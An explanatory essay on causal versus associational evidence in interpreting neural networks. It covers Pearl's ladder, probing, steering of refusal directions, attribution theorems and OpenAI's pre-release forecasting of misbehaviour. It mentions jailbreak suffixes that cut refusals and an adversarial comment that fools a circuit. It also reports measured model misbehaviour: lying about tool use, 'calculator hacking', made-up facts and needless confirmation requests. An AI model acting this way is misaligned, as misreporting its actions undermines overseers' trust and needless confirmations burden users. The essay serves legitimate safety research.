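# Is causal knowledge needed to predict and explain neural networks, or is association enough?

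## Three kinds of question about a neural network

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Engineers choose a network's general structure and then adjust millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit a large body of examples, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. A network can work very well even when its builders have little idea how, so anyone who wants to predict or explain what it does has to gather evidence, much as a biologist would with an animal. Researchers can record its outputs, read the numbers it computes along the way, change those numbers and observe the effect, or reason about what it would have done in other circumstances. They disagree about how much of this evidence has to concern causes. A reliable statistical link may be enough to predict what a network will do, and perhaps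 even to explain it, or such links may fail as soon as conditions change.

### What a network computes

A neural network passes an input, such as text turned into numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The input is x = a(0), layer l computes a(l) = f(a(l−1)) with its own function f, and the last list is the output y. In a language model, the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the network again.

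A researcher can read every number in this chain, overwrite any of them and rerun the rest of the computation, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. But the researcher cannot tell just from reading the numbers what they mean, or which of the many thousands matter for a given behaviour.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped create the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. His short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* calls the levels association, intervention and counterfactuals. They are often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. One of the note's examples, aspirin, can be used to illustrate all three.

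Association can be learned from passive observation. Pearl writes it P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. A survey would show that people who have just taken an aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache. This association is real and helps predict who has a headache, but it doesn't mean that aspirin causes headaches. An earlier headache led people to take the aspirin and also caused the pain recorded in the survey. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

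Intervention means setting a quantity's value instead of just observing it. The notation is P(y | do(x)), or P(y | do(x), z) if we also observe z afterwards. In a drug trial, a coin toss determines who gets the aspirin, so whether someone had a headache beforehand no longer affects whether they get it, and a difference between the two groups is the effect of the pill.

A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. For example, someone took an aspirin and their headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? Pearl writes this kind of question as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. A trial cannot answer it. Suppose half the aspirin group and half the control group recover within the hour. Aspirin may have no effect on anybody, or it may cure half the population and prolong the headaches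 of the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities fit the trial, but the person would have recovered anyway under the first and not under the second.

Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but data from a lower rung of the ladder do not by themselves settle questions on a higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem makes this limit precise. Answering higher-rung questions from lower-rung data requires added assumptions. For counterfactuals, these usually take the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable arises from its direct causes and from outside noise.

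### Refusal on the three rungs

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026), a paper on the evidence needed for claims about the inside of language models, uses refusal to illustrate each rung in a network. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y record whether the model refuses.

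On the bottom rung, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and asks whether h helps predict refusal, that is, whether P(y | h) differs from P(y). Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses what the probe picked up, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal.

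*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a case of this gap. It studies a direction in a model's activations, which is a fixed pattern whose strength can be measured as a single score. The score separated questions about invented places ("Capital of Norlandia?") from questions about real ones, with a difference 6.9 times the average for 2,000 random directions. But the model did not use this signal to decline the invented questions. The direction made words of refusal less likely, and removing it hardly changed the model's next-word prediction. The model still began its answer by copying the first letters of "Norlandia".

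The middle rung calls for changing h, written P(y | do(h := h̃)). Researchers have three standard ways of doing so:

- Ablation removes or neutralises an internal component to see what changes.
- Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, for instance putting activations from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way.

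If refusals become more frequent, the researcher can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn against going further by calling the altered component *the* refusal mechanism or assuming that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.

The first warning has good experimental support. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted refusal directions for eleven sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. For each set, they averaged the activations over 32 prompts that call for refusal and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones. With r as the resulting direction, scaled to length one, steering changes h to h + αr, where α sets the strength, and ablation changes h to h − (h·r)r, which removes the component along r. The eleven directions differed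 considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet steering along any of them increased refusals in nearly the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. If steering along any of eleven different directions increases refusals, success with one of them does not show that the model ordinarily relies on it.

Effects also vary from model to model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports large increases from steering in Llama models, moderate ones in Qwen and smaller ones in Gemma. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models on questions that an image could not answer. A direction taken from the models' own behaviour raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more than control directions did. The paper presents this as proof of control under the tested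 change, but does not conclude that the unmodified model computes its uncertainty that way.

Questions on the top rung are about a single event. Suppose a prompt x₀ got past the model's training, producing activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. What change to h₀ would have made the model refuse? The answer holds for that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model. Pearl's procedure is to infer the background factors behind the observed case, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step, so many claims phrased as counterfactuals are really claims about interventions. Such questions are easier to study in a network than in a patient, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt with the same random draws.

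### Causes without mechanisms

Looking inside a network is different from learning about causes, though the two are easily confused. A probe reads a network's internal activations but yields only an association. It is also possible to learn about causes without looking inside the network.

Suppose a tester sends a model each of 200 harmful requests twice, once as written and once with an odd string of characters added at the end. The model refuses 180 of the plain requests and 30 of those with the string. Only the string differed, so it caused the drop in refusals. This is second-rung knowledge, P(y | do(x = x′)), where x is the prompt, and the tester can use it to predict how the string will affect similar requests. It is black-box causal knowledge, because the tester knows how changes in the input change the output but may have no idea what happens in any layer.

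A colleague who only reads the chat logs might notice the same pattern and be on weaker ground. People who add such strings may also phrase their requests differently, and the phrasing could be doing the work. (For a complete prompt the problem does not arise. Only the prompt, the weights and the random draw affect the output, so seeing a given prompt and supplying it come to the same thing. The difference between seeing and doing appears when the question is about one feature of prompts, because features tend to arrive in company.)

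Mechanistic knowledge also includes which internal parts produce a behaviour and how. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an unusually complete example from a small model in which most weights are zero. The model had to finish lists in computer code with one closing bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list was nested. The researchers found channels that respond to opening brackets, and a component that averages this response over the text and writes the result to another channel, whose size represents the depth. Such a circuit should be easy to mislead, so the researchers wrote a code comment designed to do that, and the model closed a flat list with two brackets. The trick also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability. Testers might have found it by trial and error, but the researchers knew where to look because they understood the mechanism.

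### Predicting and explaining

Whether a forecast needs causal knowledge depends first of all on what someone means to do with it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A person in a drought who wonders about paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the weather and π the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff then has two parts:

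dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on the weather, so calculating it requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is how much the decision changes the weather, and estimating it requires causal inference. The last factor is zero for umbrellas, and the first term is zero for rain dances. In a pure umbrella problem, a predictor only needs a low error. Kleinberg and colleagues used 3,305 variables from American medical insurance claims to build a predictor that finds patients unlikely to live long enough to benefit from a new hip or knee. Its usefulness didn't depend on whether any of those variables caused death.

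People who run AI systems make some decisions that require only prediction and others that require causal knowledge. They can decide to send a request to a human reviewer by predicting that the model will probably get it wrong. But if they want to reword the model's instructions so that it gets fewer requests wrong, they need to know how the new wording would affect its errors.

Explanation answers a why-question, and its relation to prediction is less settled. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It tests whether an observer who has seen the model's answer to one question guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question better when also shown the model's own explanation. Anyone can check whether an explanation meets this standard, but a statement could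 improve the guesses by naming something that merely accompanies the behaviour, and many philosophers would deny that such a statement explains anything.

The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because researchers often use it for the altered question. Running a model on an altered question is an intervention on the input, so it belongs on Pearl's second rung. The abstract of *Position* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML uses the word even more broadly, to cover "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which it describes as often unverifiable in current studies. But anyone with access to a model can check a prediction about a new input by running the model on it.

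Inputs also differ in how familiar they are. In-distribution inputs resemble those used to fit or test a system, and out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically, as a request in cipher differs from one in plain English. An input can be new to the network but familiar to the forecaster, who has already seen many similar networks handle inputs of that type. Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues make a similar distinction in social science. Their scheme, as summarised by the University of Pennsylvania, separates describing a situation, estimating the effect of changing it, forecasting outcomes in similar situations, and predicting unseen outcomes from causal relationships, which is rare.

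So the question whether causal knowledge is necessary is really several questions, and they need not have the same answer:

- Does forecasting a network's behaviour on familiar inputs require it?
- Does forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs require it?
- Does forecasting the result of a deliberate change require it?
- Does explaining an output require it?

The third kind of question is easy to settle, because the effect of a deliberate change is causal by definition. Even there, a person may need only black-box knowledge.

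### Two positions

Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about the inside of a network need causal evidence if they are to generalise. Their central concept is identifiability, which is whether the available evidence fixes one answer or leaves several that fit equally well. Two accounts of a network can agree on every test so far and disagree on the next one. The paper also suggests that researchers in the field word their claims more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the evidence for them. Language models rated the claims, and the figure falls to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" count as harmless. The study measured how the claims were worded, not whether the findings were correct.

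One reply is that a method that works needs no further justification. Neel Nanda and colleagues have defended a pragmatic approach that judges interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. They point to probes that fail when the data change, steering directions that don't work as intended on new inputs, and edits to a model's weights that stop working when someone rephrases the question. But steering and weight edits are interventions, so second-rung experiments evidently don't guarantee that a finding will hold on unfamiliar inputs. The argument therefore has to rest on the stricter demand for identifiability. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts such failures in advance.

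In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) define understanding differently, as the ability to predict what a system will do under conditions not yet seen. A feature that allows such predictions is valuable whatever its causal role. They call this view instrumentalist, after the position in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden reality. They point out that other sciences rely on correlations. Geneticists have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance, for example, while edits to single genes can upset unrelated processes and mislead the experimenter. An engineer who knows the edge cases where an instrument tends to fail can use it safely without fully knowing why it fails. In their experiments, internal patterns predicted how small networks would treat unfamiliar inputs, even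 where the patterns worked against the predicted behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues do not deny that a variable can forecast well just by being correlated with the outcome. The dispute is over what justifies expecting the forecast to hold in untested cases. Li and colleagues could look for correlations across hundreds of networks they had trained themselves on artificial tasks with known rules, and they concede that these conditions may not hold for models in real use.

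## What theory proves about getting from association to cause

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute, because researchers have worked out what we can and cannot learn about causes from associations alone. Most of that work assumes a system whose inner equations nobody knows, such as a disease or an economy. But anyone who has a neural network's weights has its equations, so which theorems apply to someone studying a network depends partly on whether they have its weights.

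### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the central result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem is that data from one rung are almost never enough to answer every question on the rung above.

The precise version starts from a structural causal model with four parts: the observed variables, the background variables u that stand for everything outside the model, a probability P(u) for each background state, and an equation for each observed variable,

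vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ are the variable's direct causes among the observed variables. Once u has a value, the equations determine everything else. Answers on all three rungs are therefore sums over background states:

- For an association, P(y) is the total probability of the states u in which the equations give Y = y.
- For an intervention, one first replaces the equation for X with X = x, and then adds up the states in which the altered equations give Y = y.
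- For a counterfactual, one solves the original and the altered equations with the same u, and adds up the states that give the required outcome in both.

Two models agree on a rung if every question on that rung has the same answer in both. For a given true model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher rung. According to the theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have probability 0 of containing a collapse.

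The collapse between association and intervention never happens, so the word "almost" is unnecessary for that step. Whatever the true model is, another model has the same associations but different effects. If the variables depend on each other at all, one can build a rival model that reproduces the same data, in which a single hidden cause drives all the observed variables and none of them affects any other.

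Two small models show how this works. Let H be an activation that is either on or off, and let the output Y be 0 or 1. In the first model, H is a coin toss and Y copies H nine times out of ten. In the second, a hidden variable C is the coin toss, H always copies C, and Y copies C nine times out of ten. Each of the four combinations of H and Y is as common in one model as in the other. But if we switch H on by hand, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first model. In the second, the switch doesn't affect C, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

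| Probability that the output is 1 | H causes the output | C sets both |
|---|---|---|
| when H happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| when H happens to be off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| when someone switches H on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| when someone switches H off | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Switching H on in a few dozen runs would probably tell these models apart, but even a billion more observations would not. The observations only narrow P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1)) to between 0.45 and 0.95. H is already on in half of all runs, so switching it on changes nothing there, and those runs contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the other half H is off, and the data don't show what switching it on would have done, so those runs could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

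An association can even suggest that a drug helps when it actually harms. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The association arises because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Knowing who takes the drug helps to predict who will survive, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whom to treat.

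The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits, using an example a little like a network. A root variable is on or off at random. A first layer of m variables copies the root. Each of the m variables in a second layer is on only if the root and all the first-layer variables wired to it are on. Whatever the wiring, all the variables are on together or off together, so observations can't show which of the m² possible connections exist. But if an experimenter holds one first-layer variable off, the second-layer variables wired to it are always off, while the others are still on half the time. Doing this for each first-layer variable in turn takes m experiments and, if each is repeated often enough, reveals all the wiring. With 100 variables in each layer, 100 such experiments are enough to determine which of the 10,000 possible connections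 exist.

Emadi also shows that the gap shrinks to a constant number of bits, however many variables there are, under three added assumptions: the observer knows the causal graph (a diagram of which variable feeds into which), the background influences are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If some variables share hidden causes, the gap can keep growing with the number of variables even when the observer knows the graph.

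### When the weights are known

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone with a fully specified structural causal model can compute answers on all three rungs directly. A network with known weights is close to such a model, because its layer equations, a(l) = f(a(l−1)), are structural equations, and the prompt and random draws are external inputs. A researcher can therefore use the equations to compute what changing an activation does on a given prompt, despite the hierarchy theorem. The theorem limits what someone can conclude from records of the network's behaviour, including its activations, without using the equations.

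The weights leave out one part of the causal model, P(u), because they contain no information about which prompts people will send. A component's average effect depends on those prompts. If a component matters a great deal for requests in French and not at all for those in English, its average effect depends on the share of requests in French.

Even a tester who cannot see the weights can treat seeing a whole prompt and supplying it as the same thing, as the first section noted. To show why, let X be the prompt and N the random draw used in sampling, so that the output is Y = f(X, N). Then:

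P(y | do(x)) = P(f(x, N) = y)

P(y | x) = P(f(x, N) = y | X = x)

The two lines differ only in the condition X = x at the end of the second. If the draw N is independent of the prompt, this condition doesn't change the probability, so the two lines are equal. Independence is easy to arrange when an experimenter chooses the prompt, because they pick x without knowing what the draw will be.

More generally, once the values of all of a variable's direct causes are known, it makes no difference whether someone set those values or observed them. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, applies this rule to language models and proves that all three rungs coincide for questions about the whole prompt, because the prompt is the only input. Association and intervention coincide however one models the sampling noise, but the result for counterfactuals depends on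 that choice.

Logs of real use can break the equality in ways that an experiment would not. X has to include everything the model receives, such as hidden instructions from the developer and earlier turns of the conversation. The log also has to record the model version. If the developer replaced the model in March and users began asking about tax returns in April, the tax questions went to the new version, and the effects of the question and the version are mixed together in a log that omits the version. Some users also request an answer repeatedly and save only the one they like, so in the saved records the draw is no longer independent of the prompt.

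When random sampling is switched off, experiments can also answer counterfactual questions, which form the third rung. Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the counterfactual rung collapses to the interventional one in any fully deterministic model. A counterfactual question is about how the outcomes of different experiments go together, and in such a model each experiment has only one possible outcome, so there is only one possible combination. For example, a model without sampling may have answered a harmful request, and a researcher may wonder whether it would have refused had some activation been zero. Rerunning the prompt with that activation set to zero gives the answer.

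The result applies to one prompt at a time. If a model refuses 100 of 200 prompts both before and after a researcher removes a component, the totals don't show whether the removal reversed every decision or none, as in the aspirin trial. But unlike the doctor running that trial, the researcher can compare the two runs prompt by prompt.

Ibeling and Icard also prove that no amount of data, even from unlimited ideal experiments, could confirm an assumption strong enough to allow counterfactual conclusions in general. This limit doesn't apply to neural networks because engineers don't have to infer such an assumption from data. They can read the program and see that a network without sampling is deterministic, apart from small numerical variations on some hardware.

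### Features, activations and summaries

The equality for whole prompts helps little with forecasting, because most prompts of any real length have never occurred before. Forecasters have to rely on features that prompts share. Bareinboim and colleagues do not discuss language models, but the confounding in their examples carries over directly.

Suppose half the prompts in a log are about medicine. The model recommends seeing a doctor in 80% of its answers to medical prompts and 10% of its answers to others, regardless of the prompt's tone. But 90% of the medical prompts sound worried, compared with 10% of the rest. The recommendation therefore appears with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 among worried prompts and 0.17 among calm ones. Tone is strongly associated with the recommendation and would help predict it on similar prompts. But rewriting every prompt to sound worried, or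 every prompt to sound calm, would not change how often the recommendation appears, which is in 45% of answers over the whole log.

The analyst could discover this without an experiment by comparing worried and calm prompts on the same topic. In symbols, with s for tone and t for topic:

P(y | do(s)) = Σₜ P(y | s, t) P(t)

This works if topic is the only thing that varies with tone and affects the answer. Everything about a prompt that can affect the model is in the text, whereas a patient's genes may be hidden from a doctor. But the analyst still has to think of the right feature, and the log has to contain some calm medical prompts. An experimenter can write those prompts if they are missing, but there are many ways to make a prompt sound worried, and some of them also make it longer or add details about symptoms. The effect of tone therefore has no definite value until the experimenter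 chooses how to rewrite the prompts.

The derivation for whole prompts also applies to a complete layer, meaning all the activations at that layer for every token of the prompt. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, these activations determine the probabilities of the next token. For any set of activations that actually occurs, seeing it and setting it therefore give the same probabilities. This equality fails for part of a layer, such as a single activation or a direction, because the prompt also affects the rest of the layer, which has its own influence on the output. The second small model above has this structure, with C as a property of the prompt. It could also describe the direction that distinguished invented places from real ones but hardly affected the model's answers.

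A researcher with the weights can close this gap by running the intervention. But an intervention can put the network in a state that no real prompt produces, either by setting an activation to a value it never otherwise takes or by combining activations in a way that never otherwise occurs. The network will still produce an output, but the result may reveal little about how it behaves without intervention.

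Knowing the weights helps least with summaries in human terms, such as "the model refuses because it has recognised that the request is harmful". A summary variable of this kind is some function of many activations, and different activations can give it the same value. Here is a minimal example. Let h₁ and h₂ be two activations, let the summary be their sum, and let the output equal h₁. Someone asks what happens if the sum is 2. If the experimenter sets h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, the output is 2. If the experimenter sets h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, the output is 0. Both experiments set the sum to 2, and complete knowledge of the equations does not reveal which of them the question meant. Someone has to supply a translation between the human concept and the activations, and the weights alone do not pick out the right one. (Several different circuits may also fit the same behaviour.)

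### Why attribution scores can mislead

Experimenting on a network does not guarantee a correct answer about its behaviour either, because a researcher can lose the relevant information when summarising the results. A feature attribution method, for example, scores each feature of one input, such as a word or a pixel, for its contribution to the output. People often take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero to mean that changing it would make no difference.

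Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion is safe for a large class of methods. The class includes two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both compare the input with a baseline, which may be a set of typical inputs or a blank one. Two properties define the class:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
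- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its present value. For instance, the output might rise with the feature or fall with it. The user sees only the scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user correctly switches to it. Then, for every complete and linear method and every way of using the scores:

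specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

This result requires two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the short range that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in each of the ways under consideration inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the scores give the right answer.

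The proof uses the fact that the scores depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which can be far from the input. For example, if a model f has a single feature, with the input at 0 and the baseline at 2, completeness requires the score to be f(0) − f(2). If f rises from −1 to 1 as the feature goes from −1 to 1, and then falls to 0 at 2, the score is 0 − 0 = 0. The score is also 0 if f is turned upside down or is flat everywhere. So you can't tell from the score whether the model's output rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases near the input. The general proof adjusts the function's slope outside the local range to get any desired score with any local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

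The proof guarantees failure only in the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the methods' scores with how the networks responded to changed inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at that point), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

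In its usual form, SHAP intervenes on the input by replacing features with baseline values and running the model on the result, so its failure is not another case of the hierarchy theorem. It fails because it averages the outcomes of many interventions, most of them irrelevant to the user's question, into one number.

They propose running the model on the changed inputs that the user cares about, and prove that this works if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model's output moves by more than 1% when ten features change by 5%, detecting more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method soon needs a lot of compute. But it requires no access to the network's internals, and a user with a specific question may need far fewer runs than it takes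 to guarantee an answer for every possible model.

### What adapting to change requires

Besides showing what a given kind of evidence can establish, theory can show what a system must know to predict or act well. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, must have learned a causal model of its environment if it copes well with a large enough range of changes in that environment.

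In this setting, several variables influence each other. The agent sees some of them and makes one decision, and the result has some value to it. The environment can then change through "local interventions", each of which fixes a variable's value or alters it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, or through random mixtures of these. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is how far the expected value of its result falls short of the best possible.

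If the regret is zero under all these changes, then for almost all environments the agent's decisions are enough to work out the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the result. If the regret is small, the decisions are enough to work out an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ and which may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with small regret.

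The proof is based on finding the point at which the agent changes its guess, as the two small models from earlier illustrate. Suppose the agent must guess whether the output is 0 or 1. An examiner switches H on with probability q and otherwise forces the output to 0. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. The output is 1 with probability q × P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1)), so a good agent guesses 1 only when this is more than one half. If H causes the output, the agent should switch from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If C sets both, the probability never rises above one half, so the agent has no reason to switch. The examiner can therefore learn the effect of H from the guesses, even if the agent never mentions causes. With enough different mixtures, the same method recovers the whole graph.

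Richens and Everitt show that the agent has learned a causal model only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. They do not show that the agent stores this information as a graph or reasons with it. The premise is also demanding, since an agent that does well after every intervention already has considerable second-rung ability. The theorem adds that the ability to choose well for a single goal is enough to answer every other interventional question about the variables that affect that goal.

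The theorem seems to cover a person who forecasts a neural network, though this is an inference from the result and Richens and Everitt do not discuss it. The network and its prompts are the environment, the forecast is the decision, and accuracy is the goal. The formal conditions seem to fit. Richens and Everitt count classification and regression as decision tasks. They assume that the decision does not affect the environment, and a forecast normally does not change the network's output. They also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, which is true of any forecast worth making. So a person who could forecast a network almost perfectly after every local intervention on every relevant variable would, in this sense, have a causal model of it.

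The inference is much weaker than it may sound, because hardly anyone needs to forecast under such a wide range of changes. What the forecaster must know depends on which changes occur. If the mix of prompts stays the same, a forecaster can use a prompt's worried tone to predict that the model will advise seeing a doctor. That forecast will fail if the model is then used on a website where people worry about their exams, and a forecaster who knows that topic matters and tone doesn't will do better. Even then, records of both topic and tone would be enough to make the forecast without an experiment, provided that nothing else relevant has changed.

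The theorem also gives no reason to think forecasting requires knowledge of mechanisms. If only the prompts change, black-box causal knowledge may be enough. In this argument, knowing what the activations do is necessary only when someone intervenes on them or otherwise changes the network in a way that alters their effects.

Richens and Everitt conclude that if success under all these changes requires causal information, no method can guarantee that success unless its training data contain the information. This matters for forecasters who work from records alone. Their example is a system that learns from pairs of features and labels. The pairs fit equally well whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features, but the best response to some changes depends on which is true. With a network, the direction is obvious because prompts cause outputs, but the records may still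 not show which of several correlated features causes the output.

This means a forecaster can't be guaranteed to succeed under every change, but it may still succeed under the changes that actually happen. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes need only have learned part of the causal model. Their theorem is therefore consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that correlations predicted how small networks would treat one kind of unfamiliar input. Experiments would have to show whether such correlations usually hold under the changes that real networks encounter.

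## Forecasts made from a model's outputs alone

The best evidence that people can forecast a network's behaviour without looking inside it comes from OpenAI. In June 2026 it published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating how often a new chatbot model will misbehave after its public release. The forecaster needs past conversations, a copy of the new model and a way of recognising bad replies, but no theory of why the model replies as it does.

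### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Run the unreleased model on what remains, so that it writes the next reply.
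3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, have a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) flag the bad replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

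Developers may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI already had a test for this, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only forbidden content, such as help with violent crime. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

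Five of the twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
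| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The simplest forecast, that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's, proved hard to beat. The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts observed later. Deployment Simulation beat the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the category of made-up facts was enough on its own to cause that. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is already a good forecast and the simulation mostly adds its own errors, so it did better in only 3 of the 9 categories with small changes,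 compared with 8 of the 11 with large ones. The categories with large changes matter most, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Which rung the method stands on

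Let h be a conversation up to the point where the model has to reply, and let c be a kind of misbehaviour. If X is the new model, the rate after its release is

r(X) = Σₕ P(h | X in use) × P(c | h, X)

Deployment Simulation estimates this with

r(X → Y) = Σₕ P(h | Y in use) × P(c | h, X)

where Y is the current model. The last factor comes from an intervention. Someone puts X in Y's place, gives it h and records the reply, and because h is a complete prompt, it makes no difference whether a user or a tester supplied it. The other factor is an association, a record of what people happened to write while Y was in use. The method therefore combines black-box causal knowledge of the model with purely observational knowledge of its users. It uses no mechanistic knowledge.

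Reusing whole conversations also avoids the problem of correlated features. In the earlier example of worried and calm medical prompts, the analyst had to find out whether tone or topic affected the answer. In a replayed log, tone and topic occur together as often as they did in real use, so the overall rate is correct whichever of them matters. But the replay doesn't show the forecaster how each feature affects the answer, so a new mix of prompts requires a new simulation.

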